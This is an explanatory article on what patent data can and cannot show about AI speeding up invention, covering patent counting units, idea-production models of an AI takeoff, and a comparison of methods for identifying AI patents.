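# Using patent records to track how far AI is automating invention

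## What a patent record contains

A patent gives its owner the legal right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the owner must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The right usually lasts for up to 20 years from the filing date and applies only where a patent office has granted it. Nearly every country has a patent office, and in most rich countries the files go back to the nineteenth century. Together, these files form the largest public record of invention. Economists have studied it since the 1950s, when Jakob Schmookler used patent counts to trace technical change in particular industries.

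A forecaster of AI progress would use the same files to ask a newer question, whether AI is doing a growing share of the work of inventing. The answer bears on what forecasters call a takeoff, a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress. Most accounts of a takeoff begin with AI systems doing AI research. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a company with a working AI system can run more copies as soon as it has the computers. If those copies can do research, they can help build a better system, whose copies do better research, and so on. Whether this loop would accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much computing power the experiments need. The loop also requires AI to do a substantial part of the research, and patents are one place where that might show up, in AI or in other fields.

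### From the laboratory to the database

Suppose engineers at a company in Osaka develop a new coating for battery electrodes. The company could keep the coating secret, but it decides to seek a patent and files an application with the Japan Patent Office on 1 March 2024.

That day becomes the priority date, the date of the invention's first filing anywhere in the world. The OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009) recommends dating inventions by it because it is the date in the file closest to the act of inventing. Patent offices release running totals of recent filings but keep the documents confidential, so outsiders learn nothing about the invention on 1 March.

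The company now has 12 months to file abroad and still claim its March 2024 priority, under a rule that dates from the Paris Convention of 1883. It can file directly with each foreign office or make a single filing under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administers. A PCT application never becomes a patent by itself. It preserves the company's right to seek patents in all the member countries until 30 months after the priority date, here 1 September 2026. By then the company must choose the countries it wants, pay their fees and enter the "national phase". National and regional offices then decide whether to grant a patent.

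The patent office publishes the application 18 months after the priority date, on 1 September 2025. (The United States is a partial exception because it publishes some applications only if and when it grants them.) Once the application is published, a statistician can read most of the file, and the rest becomes available in stages.

| What a statistician can read | When it appears | What to watch for |
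|---|---|---|
| Priority and filing dates | Publication | Foreign filings carry later filing dates than domestic ones for inventions of the same age |
| Inventors' names and addresses | Publication | The address is usually the employer's laboratory, which may not be where the work took place |
| Owner (the "applicant") | Publication | Large groups sometimes file through an affiliate in another country, and databases seldom record later sales |
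| Title, abstract, full description | Publication | Usable for text searches |
| Classification codes, which label the technical field | Publication | Examiners assign them, and one application can carry several |
| Claims, which define what the owner may keep others from doing | Publication, and again at grant | The applicant may change them during examination |
| Citations to earlier patents and to scientific papers | With the search report in European and PCT filings, later in the United States and Japan | European examiners build the list themselves, while American applicants have to submit references |
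| Grant, refusal or withdrawal | End of examination | Depends on the office's workload as well as on the invention |
| Renewal or lapse | After grant | Found in patent registers, often not in the document |
| Forward citations, from later patents | Over the following years | Recent patents have had little time to collect any |

The standard front page has no field for the tools the inventors used or the hours they spent. It can show that three people in Osaka invented a coating, but not whether they mixed two hundred samples by hand or let a model choose the best five. The applicant may or may not mention this in the description, so anyone measuring AI's share of the work must infer it from other evidence.

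Publication also doesn't mean that the patent office has found merit in the application. In Japan, the office treats an application as withdrawn unless the applicant requests an examination within three years of filing. If the company requests one, an examiner searches the "prior art", meaning everything relevant that was already public. The examiner then judges whether the coating is the kind of thing a patent can protect, whether it is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, and whether industry could use it. The company can argue back or rewrite its claims. A decision typically takes two to eight years from filing. After a grant, the patent lapses if the owner stops paying renewal fees, which are due every year in most countries. If the company keeps paying, the Japanese patent ends in 2044.

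In December 2026, the coating would appear in the databases as a published Japanese application and a published PCT application, quite possibly with no decision yet on either side of the Pacific. The countries the company chose in September would probably not be visible yet either, since the OECD estimates that offices take about six months to publish that step.

### Why the totals disagree

Suppose the company also files in the United States, Europe and China. Its one coating will then account for four applications at four offices, or three grants if one office refuses. Together the filings make up one patent family, which is the set of all filings that cover the same invention. They also count as one international patent family, which is a patent family that offices in two or more jurisdictions have published. All of these are reasonable units, and a headline about "patents" may be counting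 any of them.

Patent figures in headlines are mostly counts of applications. Applicants worldwide filed a record 3.9 million in 2025, up 6% from 2024 and the fastest growth in nearly a decade (WIPO, 2026). Applicants in China filed 1.9 million, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). The United States followed with 489,766, then Japan with 466,301 and South Korea with 319,210. India's total rose 37.5% to 105,163.

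The country figures complicate any link between the record and the spread of capable AI systems. WIPO's *Patents highlights* reports that American applicants filed 501,831 applications in 2024. The United States is home to several leading AI companies, but its applicants filed about 2% fewer applications in 2025, while Japanese applicants filed about 11% more.

The total of 3.9 million applications overstates the number of inventions, because an invention is counted once for every office that receives it. Counting patent families removes most of this duplication. WIPO counted 2.17 million families in 2022, up from 0.95 million in 2008. However, family figures can run up to three years behind.

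International patent families, which are filed at two or more offices, are far fewer. Of the families created between 2020 and 2022, 85.6% stayed at a single office. If the remaining 14.4% held for 2022 alone, about 310,000 of that year's families were international. Much of the gap comes from China, whose applicants created nearly 70% of all families in 2022 and file 96.7% of theirs at only one office. These shares imply that roughly two in five families from the rest of the world reach a second office, though this is a rough estimate because it combines figures for 2022 with figures for 2020 to 2022.

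Filing abroad takes money and effort, so applicants tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable, and statisticians use foreign filing as a rough filter for value. WIPO's version of this filter is the "foreign-oriented" family, which its *Industrial Property Statistics Glossary* defines as one with at least one filing office outside the applicant's home country. This differs slightly from an international patent family. A Canadian firm that files only in the United States has a foreign-oriented family but not an international one, because it filed at a single office. Counting only foreign-oriented families changes the ranking of countries. The United States led in 2020–2021 with 20.6% of the world total, ahead of Japan with 18% and China with 12.4%.

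The choice of which filings to count can even determine whether invention appears to be accelerating. While total applications grew by 6% in 2025, PCT applications grew by 0.7%, to about 275,900, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). Over the five years from 2020, PCT applications grew by an average of 0.1% a year. Part of the difference is timing, because a PCT filing can come a year after the first filing at home, but a one-year lag cannot explain five flat years when total applications rose in each of them. The recent growth in total applications has come mainly from people seeking protection in their own country. In 2024 these resident filings rose by 6.8%, while filings by non-residents did not grow.

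Counts of granted patents leave out applications that were refused or abandoned, and a single year's grants mix inventions from many earlier years. The choice of date can change both the total and the ranking of countries. The OECD 'counted' patents granted by the European Patent Office to inventors in OECD countries, using 2000 as the year. By grant date, there were 27,139, and the United States had the largest share, with 26% to Germany's 21%. By priority date, there were 31,210, and Germany had the largest share, with 29% to the United States' 18%.

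How much a single application covers varies between patent offices. Japanese applications have traditionally contained fewer claims than others, so an inventor in Japan might need several applications to get the protection that one would give elsewhere. This is why the OECD advises against using counts from different offices to compare how inventive countries are.

Grouping filings into families avoids that problem but requires a rule for when two filings cover the same invention. The European Patent Office gives an example of five documents that draw on three priority filings in overlapping combinations. Grouping all documents with any direct or indirect link gives one family. Grouping documents that share at least one priority gives three, with some documents in two of them. Requiring exactly the same priorities gives four. The OECD's "triadic" families also require the applicant to have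 filed in Europe and Japan and obtained a grant in the United States. This selects valuable inventions and makes countries easier to compare, but analysts have to wait for the American grant.

### AI patents, AI-assisted inventions and AI-made inventions

All these units count inventions of every kind, so an analyst studying AI has to pick out the relevant ones. The phrase "AI patent" makes it easy to confuse what an invention is about with how people arrived at it.

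In the strict sense, an AI patent is a patent whose subject is an AI technique or a use of AI. An example is Google's US patent on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. It names eight human inventors, and it would be an AI patent even if they had used no AI to develop the invention.

An AI-assisted invention is one that people made with the help of AI, in any field. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which compounds would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They ran it on a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates and tested the most promising in the laboratory. One of them, a compound once studied as a diabetes treatment, proved to be a powerful antibiotic, which they named halicin. The researchers chose the goal, assembled the training data and did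 the experiments, while the network narrowed the search. A patent on such a drug would be a medical patent, and it could have the same classification codes as a patent on a drug that chemists had found without a computer.

An AI-made invention is one whose central idea came from an AI system. The best-known candidate is a food container with a fractal-shaped wall. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to patent it in 2018, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. Thaler says DABUS conceived the container by itself. Courts in the United States and Britain did not decide whether this was true, because they held that the law requires a human inventor. Their rulings give an applicant whose invention really was AI-made a strong reason to name a person as the inventor, or not to file.

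The categories can overlap. If engineers use a language model to help design a better neural network and then patent the network, the result is both an AI patent and an AI-assisted invention. But one category can grow without the other. Human engineers might file many more patents on chatbots without any help from AI, and AI could take over half the work of drug discovery without adding any patents about AI.

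Most published figures for "AI patents" count only patents whose subject is AI, because analysts can search for an invention's subject across millions of documents. The subject appears in the title, the claims and the classification codes (G06N, for instance, covers machine learning). The forecaster's question is about AI-assisted and AI-made inventions, and patent offices have no code for these.

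## How faster research would change patent counts

Patent records have no code for AI-assisted inventions, but an analyst can still look for their effect in the total number of applications. If AI helps researchers invent more, that number should rise, though it can also rise when nobody is inventing more.

### Three ways for a count to grow

The number of applications in a year is the product of three quantities:

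applications = inventions × propensity to patent × applications per patented invention

The propensity to patent is the share of inventions for which someone files an application. The number of applications for each of these inventions is above one when a company files in several countries or splits the invention across several applications.

This equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the companies' motives are. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of the count. If inventions grow by 2% a year, the propensity to patent by 1% and applications per invention by 3%, applications grow by about 6%. (The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates and a good approximation for small annual ones.)

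Suppose an industry's applications rise from 10,000 to 15,000. The figures below are invented, and all four explanations fit the same rise.

| | Inventions | Propensity to patent | Applications per patented invention | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50% | 2 | 10,000 |
| Research boom | 15,000 | 50% | 2 | 15,000 |
| More filing, no boom | 10,000 | 60% | 2.5 | 15,000 |
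| More filing, fewer inventions | 9,000 | 67% | 2.5 | 15,000 |
| Bigger boom, more secrecy | 20,000 | 37.5% | 2 | 15,000 |

Someone who has only the totals can't tell these apart. Counting patent families instead of applications helps with inventions that companies file in several countries, but not with products covered by several separate patents. *On the Origins of the Worldwide Surge in Patenting* (Danguy, de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2013) cites a survey of 614 European patents in which about five patents protected each innovation on average.

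In two sets of survey estimates, the propensity to patent differs widely between industries. Drug companies sought patents on 79% of their inventions in one set and 95% in the other. For textiles and clothing the figures were 8% and 9%, and for basic metals 15% and 4%. So a hundred extra drug inventions produced by AI would add far more to the patent count than a hundred extra alloys. The overall propensity can also rise without any company changing its habits, if research shifts toward industries that patent heavily.

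Danguy and colleagues applied this kind of decomposition to data from 18 industries in 19 countries from 1987 to 2005, when patent applications rose steeply at several large offices. The ratio of first filings to research and development (R&D) spending stayed roughly constant, whereas it should have risen if research had become more productive. But the number of applications at the American and European offices grew from the early 1990s. They concluded that companies were seeking protection in more countries, not getting more inventions out of each unit of research.

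That result complicates the use of international filings as a filter for quality. An earlier paper, *A policy insight into the R&D-patent relationship* (de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2009), found that international filings reflected differences in research productivity, while domestic first filings mainly reflected differences in the propensity to patent. International filings may therefore be better for comparing countries' research productivity, but may still mislead about trends when companies everywhere start to file abroad more.

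### Where AI enters the production of ideas

The identity takes the number of inventions as given. To explain that number, economists who study growth use an idea production function, and many models of an AI takeoff contain some version of it:

$$\dot{A} = \delta \, S^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the stock of existing ideas, and $\dot{A}$ is the number of new ideas per year.
- $S$ is research input, such as the number of researchers.
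- $\delta$ is a constant for how efficiently researchers turn effort into ideas.
- $\lambda$ measures how well research adds up. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work, so at 0.75 twice as many researchers produce only about 68% more.
- $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, in the sense that a given percentage improvement takes more research than the last one did.

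Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of the stock, $\delta S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, $\beta$ is zero, and a fixed number of researchers can keep the stock growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had multiplied without a matching acceleration in growth. In his version, $\beta$ is positive, and steady growth requires ever more research. The long-run growth rate is then $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of research input. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\beta$ is 2 and research input grows by 4% a year, the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year.

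The simplest way to add AI is to treat it as extra research input. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 4,000. $S$ is then five times as large, and if $\lambda$ is 0.75 the company produces about 3.3 times as many new ideas.

A takeoff also needs a feedback loop. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, and each advance lets a laboratory run proportionally more AI researchers on the same computers. $S$ then grows in step with $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, each advance raises the growth rate. If $\beta$ is greater, the growth rate falls, because the added AI researchers don't fully offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

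### The steps AI cannot shorten

AI can also enter the model task by task. A research project consists of reading, designing, building, testing and writing up, and AI may take over some of these long before it can do them all. Suppose the tasks follow one another, and AI takes over a share $f$ of the project's time and does that part instantly. Only $1-f$ of the original time remains, so the project runs faster by a factor of

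$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating tasks that take up half of research time makes research twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed again, so automating the last few tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first few. These figures overstate the speedup because they assume that automated tasks take no time. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times human speed, the whole project runs only 5.3 times as fast.

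In many fields the remaining tasks are physical tests. A battery engineer has to charge and discharge a cell hundreds of times to learn how it ages, a plant breeder has to wait for the crop to grow, and a doctor running a clinical trial has to recruit patients and then follow them for months or years. AI can still reduce the number of tests by choosing better candidates, as the neural network did in the search for halicin, and time saved this way counts toward $f$. But it can't measure a patient's five-year survival in less than five years. Software research has fewer such waits, although experiments on AI systems can take a lot of computing time.

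The effect of faster research on patent counts depends on whether the slow step comes before or after filing. Companies tend to file early in a research project, as the economist Zvi Griliches (1990) noted in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, and most R&D money goes into later development. Suppose a hypothetical drug project takes four years of laboratory work before the patent application and six years of safety tests and trials after it. If AI removes three of the first four years, the company files four times as fast but finishes the drug only about 1.4 times as fast. Patent counts could therefore show a large speed-up in drug research well before patients benefited much. But the counts might not show this if the company can't afford to test four times as many drugs and so doesn't look for them.

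### Patents as a measure of research productivity

All of this would be easier to check if economists could observe inventions directly. Griliches set out the difficulty in a small model. The quantity of interest is $K$, the new economically valuable knowledge that research produces. Nobody can observe it, but research spending $R$ and patents $P$ are both on record:

$$K = R + u, \qquad P = aK + v$$

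$u$ stands for everything that makes research more or less fruitful than its budget suggests, $a$ is the usual number of patents per unit of knowledge, and $v$ stands for everything else that affects patenting. Combining the two equations gives $P = aR + au + v$. AI that made researchers more productive would raise $u$, and a trend toward filing more patents would raise $v$. An economist who compares patents with spending sees only their combined effect.

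In the studies Griliches reviewed, differences in R&D spending typically accounted for about 90% of the variation in patenting between firms, but only about 30% when researchers followed the same firms over time. He concluded that patent counts are a much poorer guide to short-term changes in what research produces than to differences between firms. An acceleration in research over two or three years would be a short-term change, so it would be hard to detect in patent counts.

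Long-run trends in patent counts are also hard to interpret. Schmookler, the pioneer of patent statistics, hoped patents would explain the growing efficiency of the American economy, but he found little correlation and came to treat them as a measure of inventive effort instead. Griliches traced the 1970s fall in US patent grants, which looked like a decline in invention, to tight budgets at the Patent Office. He also doubted that the long decline in patents per R&D dollar meant research was yielding less, and thought the meaning of a patent had changed.

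Patents vary so much in value that a simple count can be almost irrelevant. Using data on which European patents owners paid to renew, Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes estimated that 5 to 10% of patents held half the total value of patent rights. They also found that patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany between 1965 and 1975. But Griliches reports that the estimated value of those patents per scientist barely changed in Britain and Germany and fell only slightly in France.

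*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of research productivity, measures ideas by their effects instead of counting patents. It defines ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage improvement, then divides the rate of improvement by the number of researchers that the R&D budget could hire. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research by 2014. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

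These figures also give estimates of $\beta$ of about 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. With $\lambda$ at 1, the value assumed for these estimates, chips would meet the condition for accelerating progress, but the wider economy would not. This is only a rough guide to a takeoff because the estimates describe human research, and $A$ would have to measure whatever determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

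In the chip study, Bloom and colleagues use patents to sort R&D spending by field. One version of their calculation counts only a share of Intel's R&D, equal to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, which was 75% in 1970 and 8% in 2010. This seems a sensible use of patents because it depends on what they are about, not on how many there are.

If regulation or weak competition slows growth, measuring ideas by growth will wrongly show a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore asked separately how much R&D it takes to produce a patent and how much growth follows from one. They linked patents to census records for all American private businesses with employees. Patents per R&D dollar, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017, although they fell among publicly listed companies, which many earlier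 studies relied on. A firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. The part of firms' growth that patents did not account for, however, weakened.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the idea production function with $\lambda$ at 1, new ideas per researcher equal $\delta A^{1-\beta}$, and percentage growth per researcher equals $\delta A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas, $A$, quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many ideas but contributes half as much percentage growth. So patents per R&D dollar can rise while exponential growth gets harder to sustain, at least when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

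Under the accounting identity, the explanation could also be that firms now file more patents for each invention. Fort and colleagues give some evidence against this. Heavily cited patents also rose relative to R&D, as did "breakthrough" patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents and resemble later ones. If patents had become trivial, the link between a firm's patents and its sales per worker should have weakened, but it did not. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones might be getting harder to find.

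Patents per R&D dollar were already rising in the United States before generative AI could have contributed. The main patent series showing this ends with applications filed in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. A forecaster who finds the ratio rising in the 2020s would therefore need to show that it is rising faster than before.

### Generative AI as a method of invention

Some inventions make it easier to invent other things. The idea goes back to Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, which called the breeding technique a method of invention because breeders could use it to develop varieties for many places. The technique worked only for corn, so *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) uses it to show that a method of invention need not be general.

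*Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares today's generative AI with three older technologies. The light bulb raised productivity as people adopted it, but productivity growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The electric dynamo kept growth up for longer because it led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts, which makes it what economists call a general-purpose technology. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, which makes it an "invention in the method of invention". Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, though they expect the productivity gains to take a long time.

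A better microscope raises $\delta$ in the idea production function. Whether it also raises growth permanently depends on $\beta$. It does in Romer's model, but in Jones's it produces a temporary burst of extra ideas, and growth then returns to the rate that growth in research input allows, though this could take decades. A sustained effect would require AI to keep improving or research input to keep growing faster.

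The classification is also qualitative, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how large a rise in patents to expect. Patents are also part of the evidence for it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), a longer working paper by the same authors, lists them as an indicator alongside companies' earnings calls and the topics of people's AI queries. It would be circular to infer from patents that AI speeds up research and then use that conclusion to explain a rise in patents. The authors' confidence has varied too. The summary of the 2026 paper refers to "clear signs" that generative AI is both types of technology, while *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), which they posted a few months later, finds "suggestive evidence".

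### A growth model fitted to international applications

One recent paper does connect a mathematical model of knowledge directly to patent filings and to AI. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, models the rate $v$ at which the world produces knowledge:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a v^2 (1 - b v) - c v$$

The first term represents knowledge creating more knowledge, which he calls autocatalysis. By itself, this term would make $v$ grow faster and faster and become infinite on a finite date. The factor $1-bv$ prevents this by slowing growth as $v$ approaches a ceiling of $1/b$, which stands for limited resources and environmental damage. The final term covers knowledge that people lose, stop using or can't find among false information. Unlike the idea production function, the equation has no separate term for researchers, funding or AI systems, so a change in any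 of them can enter only as a change in $a$, $b$ or $c$.

Dolgonosov estimates these coefficients from the number of PCT applications filed each year. A PCT application lets a company seek patents in many countries later. The series begins in 1978, but he treats the first two decades as a start-up period and fits the curve from 1998. The fitted S-curve levels off around 2020, with a ceiling of about 300,000 applications a year. He argues that engineers had made little use of AI by then, so the plateau reflects invention without it. As they adopt AI, he expects the coefficients to change and filings to grow again, which he calls a "phase transition".

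The published coefficients do not produce the published curve. They give 15,000 applications a year in 1900, growing at only 0.2% annually. Solving the equation numerically from there gives about 25,000 applications in 2020, less than a tenth of the real number, and the curve does not reach half its ceiling until the 2090s. The cause appears to be an algebra mistake in the paper's formula for how $v$ changes over time, where one term is half the size it should be. With the mistake left in, the curve passes its halfway point around 2007 and flattens around 2020, much like the real series.

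Other coefficients might repair the fit, but a good fit would still be weak evidence for the equation. The curve has four adjustable numbers, and many equations can reproduce the shape of PCT applications, which rose and then flattened. Dolgonosov supports the match with a graph but doesn't test his equation against a simpler S-curve. He also didn't use the filings to estimate how fast the world loses knowledge, and instead adopted a rough figure of about 100 years for the lifetime of a technology.

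The plateau is also probably a poor measure of the world's production of knowledge. Total applications kept rising while PCT applications stayed flat, and an applicant who wants protection only at home does not need the PCT. The flat series may therefore reflect how many companies plan to file abroad. A limit on the planet's resources is an unlikely explanation for a plateau in one filing route while the others keep growing.

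Dolgonosov expects AI to speed up knowledge production in the second half of the 2020s, but he does not estimate by how much, and the prediction does not come from the fit. He lets the model's coefficients change as knowledge accumulates, but says that the data needed to calibrate those changes "do not exist yet". The upturn had not arrived by 2025, when PCT applications barely grew. A later rise in applications would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because the model counts every application as new knowledge, including any that companies file only because filing has become cheaper.

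## Ways of counting patents about AI

Total patent applications cover every field, so a rise in them does not show whether AI is a growing field of invention. An analyst has to identify the AI patents first, and no single classification code covers them all. A patent on a new kind of neural network will normally have the code G06N, but a patent on a hearing aid that contains a neural network may have only the codes for hearing aids.

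Researchers identify AI patents by searching for keywords, combining keywords with classification codes, looking for citations to AI research, or training a machine-learning model to recognize them. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) tried one version of each method on US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The smallest set they found contained 54,145 patents and the largest 595,047.

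Any of these methods can select patents that aren't about AI and miss patents that are. Precision is the share of selected patents that are about AI. Recall is the share of all AI patents that the method selects. A method that selected every patent would have perfect recall but very low precision.

### Searching for words

In a keyword search, the researcher writes a list of terms, and a program selects every patent that contains at least one of them. Hötte and colleagues used a list of more than 40 terms that the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern published in 2018. The list covers learning algorithms, robotics and "symbolic systems", which are programs that reason by manipulating logical symbols. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that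 four of the terms find most of the patents: "machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition".

Searching for the word "robot" brings in many false positives, because a factory arm that repeats the same weld needs no AI. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) separates conventional robots from robots with AI built in, using patent families from 1980 to 2019. Patents on conventional robots grew gradually, while patents on AI-enhanced robots accelerated sharply from the early 2010s. A search for "robot" counts both. This may be why Fanuc, a Japanese maker of factory robots, ranks fourth among companies in the keyword set but is not in the top ten in any of the other three.

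A search that covers the full description, as this one did, can also pick up passing mentions. It might count a patent on warehouse shelving because the text says a neural network could plan the layout. Most of the inventions it misses are described in terms the researcher didn't think of, including terms coined after the list was written.

### Adding classification codes

WIPO published a method in 2019 that combines keywords with classification codes. Some patents qualify through their codes alone, some through keywords alone, and some only through both. Requiring both allows the method to include ambiguous terms such as "clustering", which can mean grouping data or connecting servers. The code helps to show which one the applicant meant. The method also searches for keywords only in the title, abstract and claims, which should reduce the number of patents counted because they mention AI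 in passing.

Searches of this kind tend to have high precision but low recall, according to Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*. Part of the reason is that the codes limit which patents the search covers. In the comparison by Hötte and colleagues, 95% of the patents that WIPO's method selected were in the "physics" section of the classification, which includes computing. Such a search could easily miss an AI invention that examiners filed only under chemistry or medicine.

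Patent offices also add, split and retire codes, especially in fast-moving fields. Pairolero and colleagues could not reuse the searches they had written for their 2021 dataset because many of the codes no longer existed. Some databases keep the codes a patent had at publication, while others update them. An analyst who mixes the two could mistake a revision of the codes for a change in invention.

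### Following citations to AI research

Another approach is to count patents that cite AI research. Hötte and colleagues counted a patent if it cited at least one paper that the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, classifies as artificial intelligence. They matched citations to papers using a public database and kept only the more reliable matches. Of these, 99.5% are correct, and they include 93% of all true matches.

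Those figures describe how well the database links patents to papers. They don't show how many of the selected patents are about AI. Pharmaceutical companies own 17% of the patents in the citation set but only about 1% in each of the others. A chemist may cite an AI paper because it describes a statistical technique that was useful in the laboratory, even though the patent is on a molecule. (Such a citation can be a sign that the inventors used AI, which is a separate question.)

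Recall is also limited, because only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cite any science. If a company patents a new speech-recognition system and cites only earlier patents, this method will miss it.

### Training a classifier

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses machine learning to find AI patents. It released its AI Patent Dataset in 2021, and the current version covers 15.4 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. The dataset divides AI into eight components: machine learning, computer vision, speech, natural language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, evolutionary computation, and AI hardware. For each component, the office built a separate model:

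1. **Positive examples.** The researchers wrote narrow searches in four classification systems. To be confident that the examples were right, they kept only documents that all four searches returned.
2. **Negative examples.** They set aside everything with close links to the positive examples through citations, patent families or classification codes, and drew negative examples at random from the rest.
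3. **Training.** A neural network learned to tell the two groups apart from the words in the abstract and claims. In the original version, it also received a list of the patents that each document cited or that cited it.
4. **Scoring.** The network gave every document a score between 0 and 1. With the standard threshold of 50%, a document counts as AI if it scores at least 0.5 on any of the eight components.

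The negative examples were too easy. Training a network to distinguish neural networks from paint recipes does little to help it distinguish AI from ordinary software, which is harder. For the 2023 update, graduate students in AI therefore labeled 1,147 documents that an earlier model had classified with low confidence. Pairolero and colleagues also added documents labeled by patent examiners and some newer AI patents. To turn words into numbers, they switched to BERT for Patents, a language model that takes the surrounding text into account. They dropped the citations, partly because the network could handle only 50,000 different ones, while the training patents cited more than 760,000.

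With these changes, the new version finds about 50% more AI documents per year than the old one at the standard threshold. At least one version labeled 2.6 million documents published up to 2020 as AI, but the two versions disagreed on 55% of them. Many of these disagreements were large. In 42% of the disagreements about machine learning, one version gave the document a probability of at least 90% of being AI and the other gave it 10% or less.

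When Pairolero and colleagues checked a sample of disagreements by hand, the new version had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. Those figures come from only 30 documents. In a second check, reviewers read 300 documents that only the new version had labeled as AI and agreed with the label on just 39%. If that share holds for all 1.1 million such documents, nearly 700,000 of them are not about AI.

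Programs that process a signal and produce a result are often difficult to classify, because it is hard to say when this becomes AI. USPTO's *Inventing AI* (2020) uses a 2006 patent from the University of Minnesota to illustrate the spread of AI into other fields. The invention measures visibility in fog, rain and snow by fitting a curve to data from a video camera. The office's classifier put it under computer vision, though many people would call it ordinary image processing.

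Human experts also struggle to draw this boundary. Patent examiners who specialize in AI achieved only 35% precision and 82% recall when they labeled a random sample for the original dataset. The new model recognized only 41% of the positive examples in its own training data for evolutionary computation, in which a program improves its solutions through simulated mutation and selection.

### Why a wrong list can give the right total

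An analyst who needs only the number of AI patents can tolerate many mistakes, provided they cancel out. The number of correctly selected patents can be written in two ways:

$$\text{real AI patents} \times \text{recall} = \text{selected patents} \times \text{precision}$$

If precision equals recall, the number of patents selected equals the actual number of AI patents, even if many of the selections are wrong. In a test of the original dataset at the 50% threshold, precision was 40.5% and recall was 37.5%. These figures imply that the total was only about 7% too low, even though roughly three in five of the selected patents were not about AI. Such a list might be good enough for estimating a total, but it would be a poor guide to which companies are doing the inventing.

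Raising the threshold removes doubtful documents, which usually improves precision and lowers recall. For estimating totals with the new version, Pairolero and colleagues suggest a threshold between 81% and 90%. They chose this range by matching the new version's totals to the old version's, with the old version set at the threshold where its precision and recall were equal. The best match was 81% for 2000 to 2014 and 90% from 2017 onward.

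The new version shows faster growth than the old one at any fixed threshold in that range, so a forecaster who switched versions could mistake the effect of the software change for an acceleration in AI patenting.

### Four methods on the same patents

Hötte and colleagues used the original version of the AI Patent Dataset in their comparison, not the update. The table gives their main results, with growth measured over each whole decade.

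| | Keywords | Codes and keywords (WIPO) | Citations to AI papers | Classifier (USPTO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, 1990–2019 | 54,145 | 158,652 | 178,004 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 1990–1999 | 98% | 238% | 669% | 387% |
| Growth, 2000–2009 | 39% | 121% | 132% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010–2019 | 377% | 302% | 91% | 107% |
| Share with public research support, 2010–2017 | 33% | 28% | 52% | 22% |

Together, the methods selected about 732,000 different patents, but only 10,062 of these, or 1.37%, were in all four sets. The share is low partly because the sets differ so much in size. The smallest set, the keyword patents, held only about 7% of the total, so the overlap could not have been larger than that. But even among the keyword patents, fewer than one in five were in all three of the other sets. For any two methods, the patents they shared never made up much more than 20% of the patents that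 either one selected in a given year.

The methods also give different estimates of AI's share of US patents. The estimates are all 1 to 2% for the 1990s, but they range from 3% to 17% for 2019, with the USPTO classifier giving the highest.

The methods also disagree about growth rates, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for signs of a takeoff. The number of patents found by keyword nearly quintupled between 2010 and 2019, while the number found by the classifier doubled. Growth was faster than in the 2000s in the keyword and WIPO sets, but slower in the other two. Hötte and colleagues warn that the keyword result may partly reflect a fashion for machine learning. The keyword list dates from 2018, so it contains the terms that had become popular over the previous decade.

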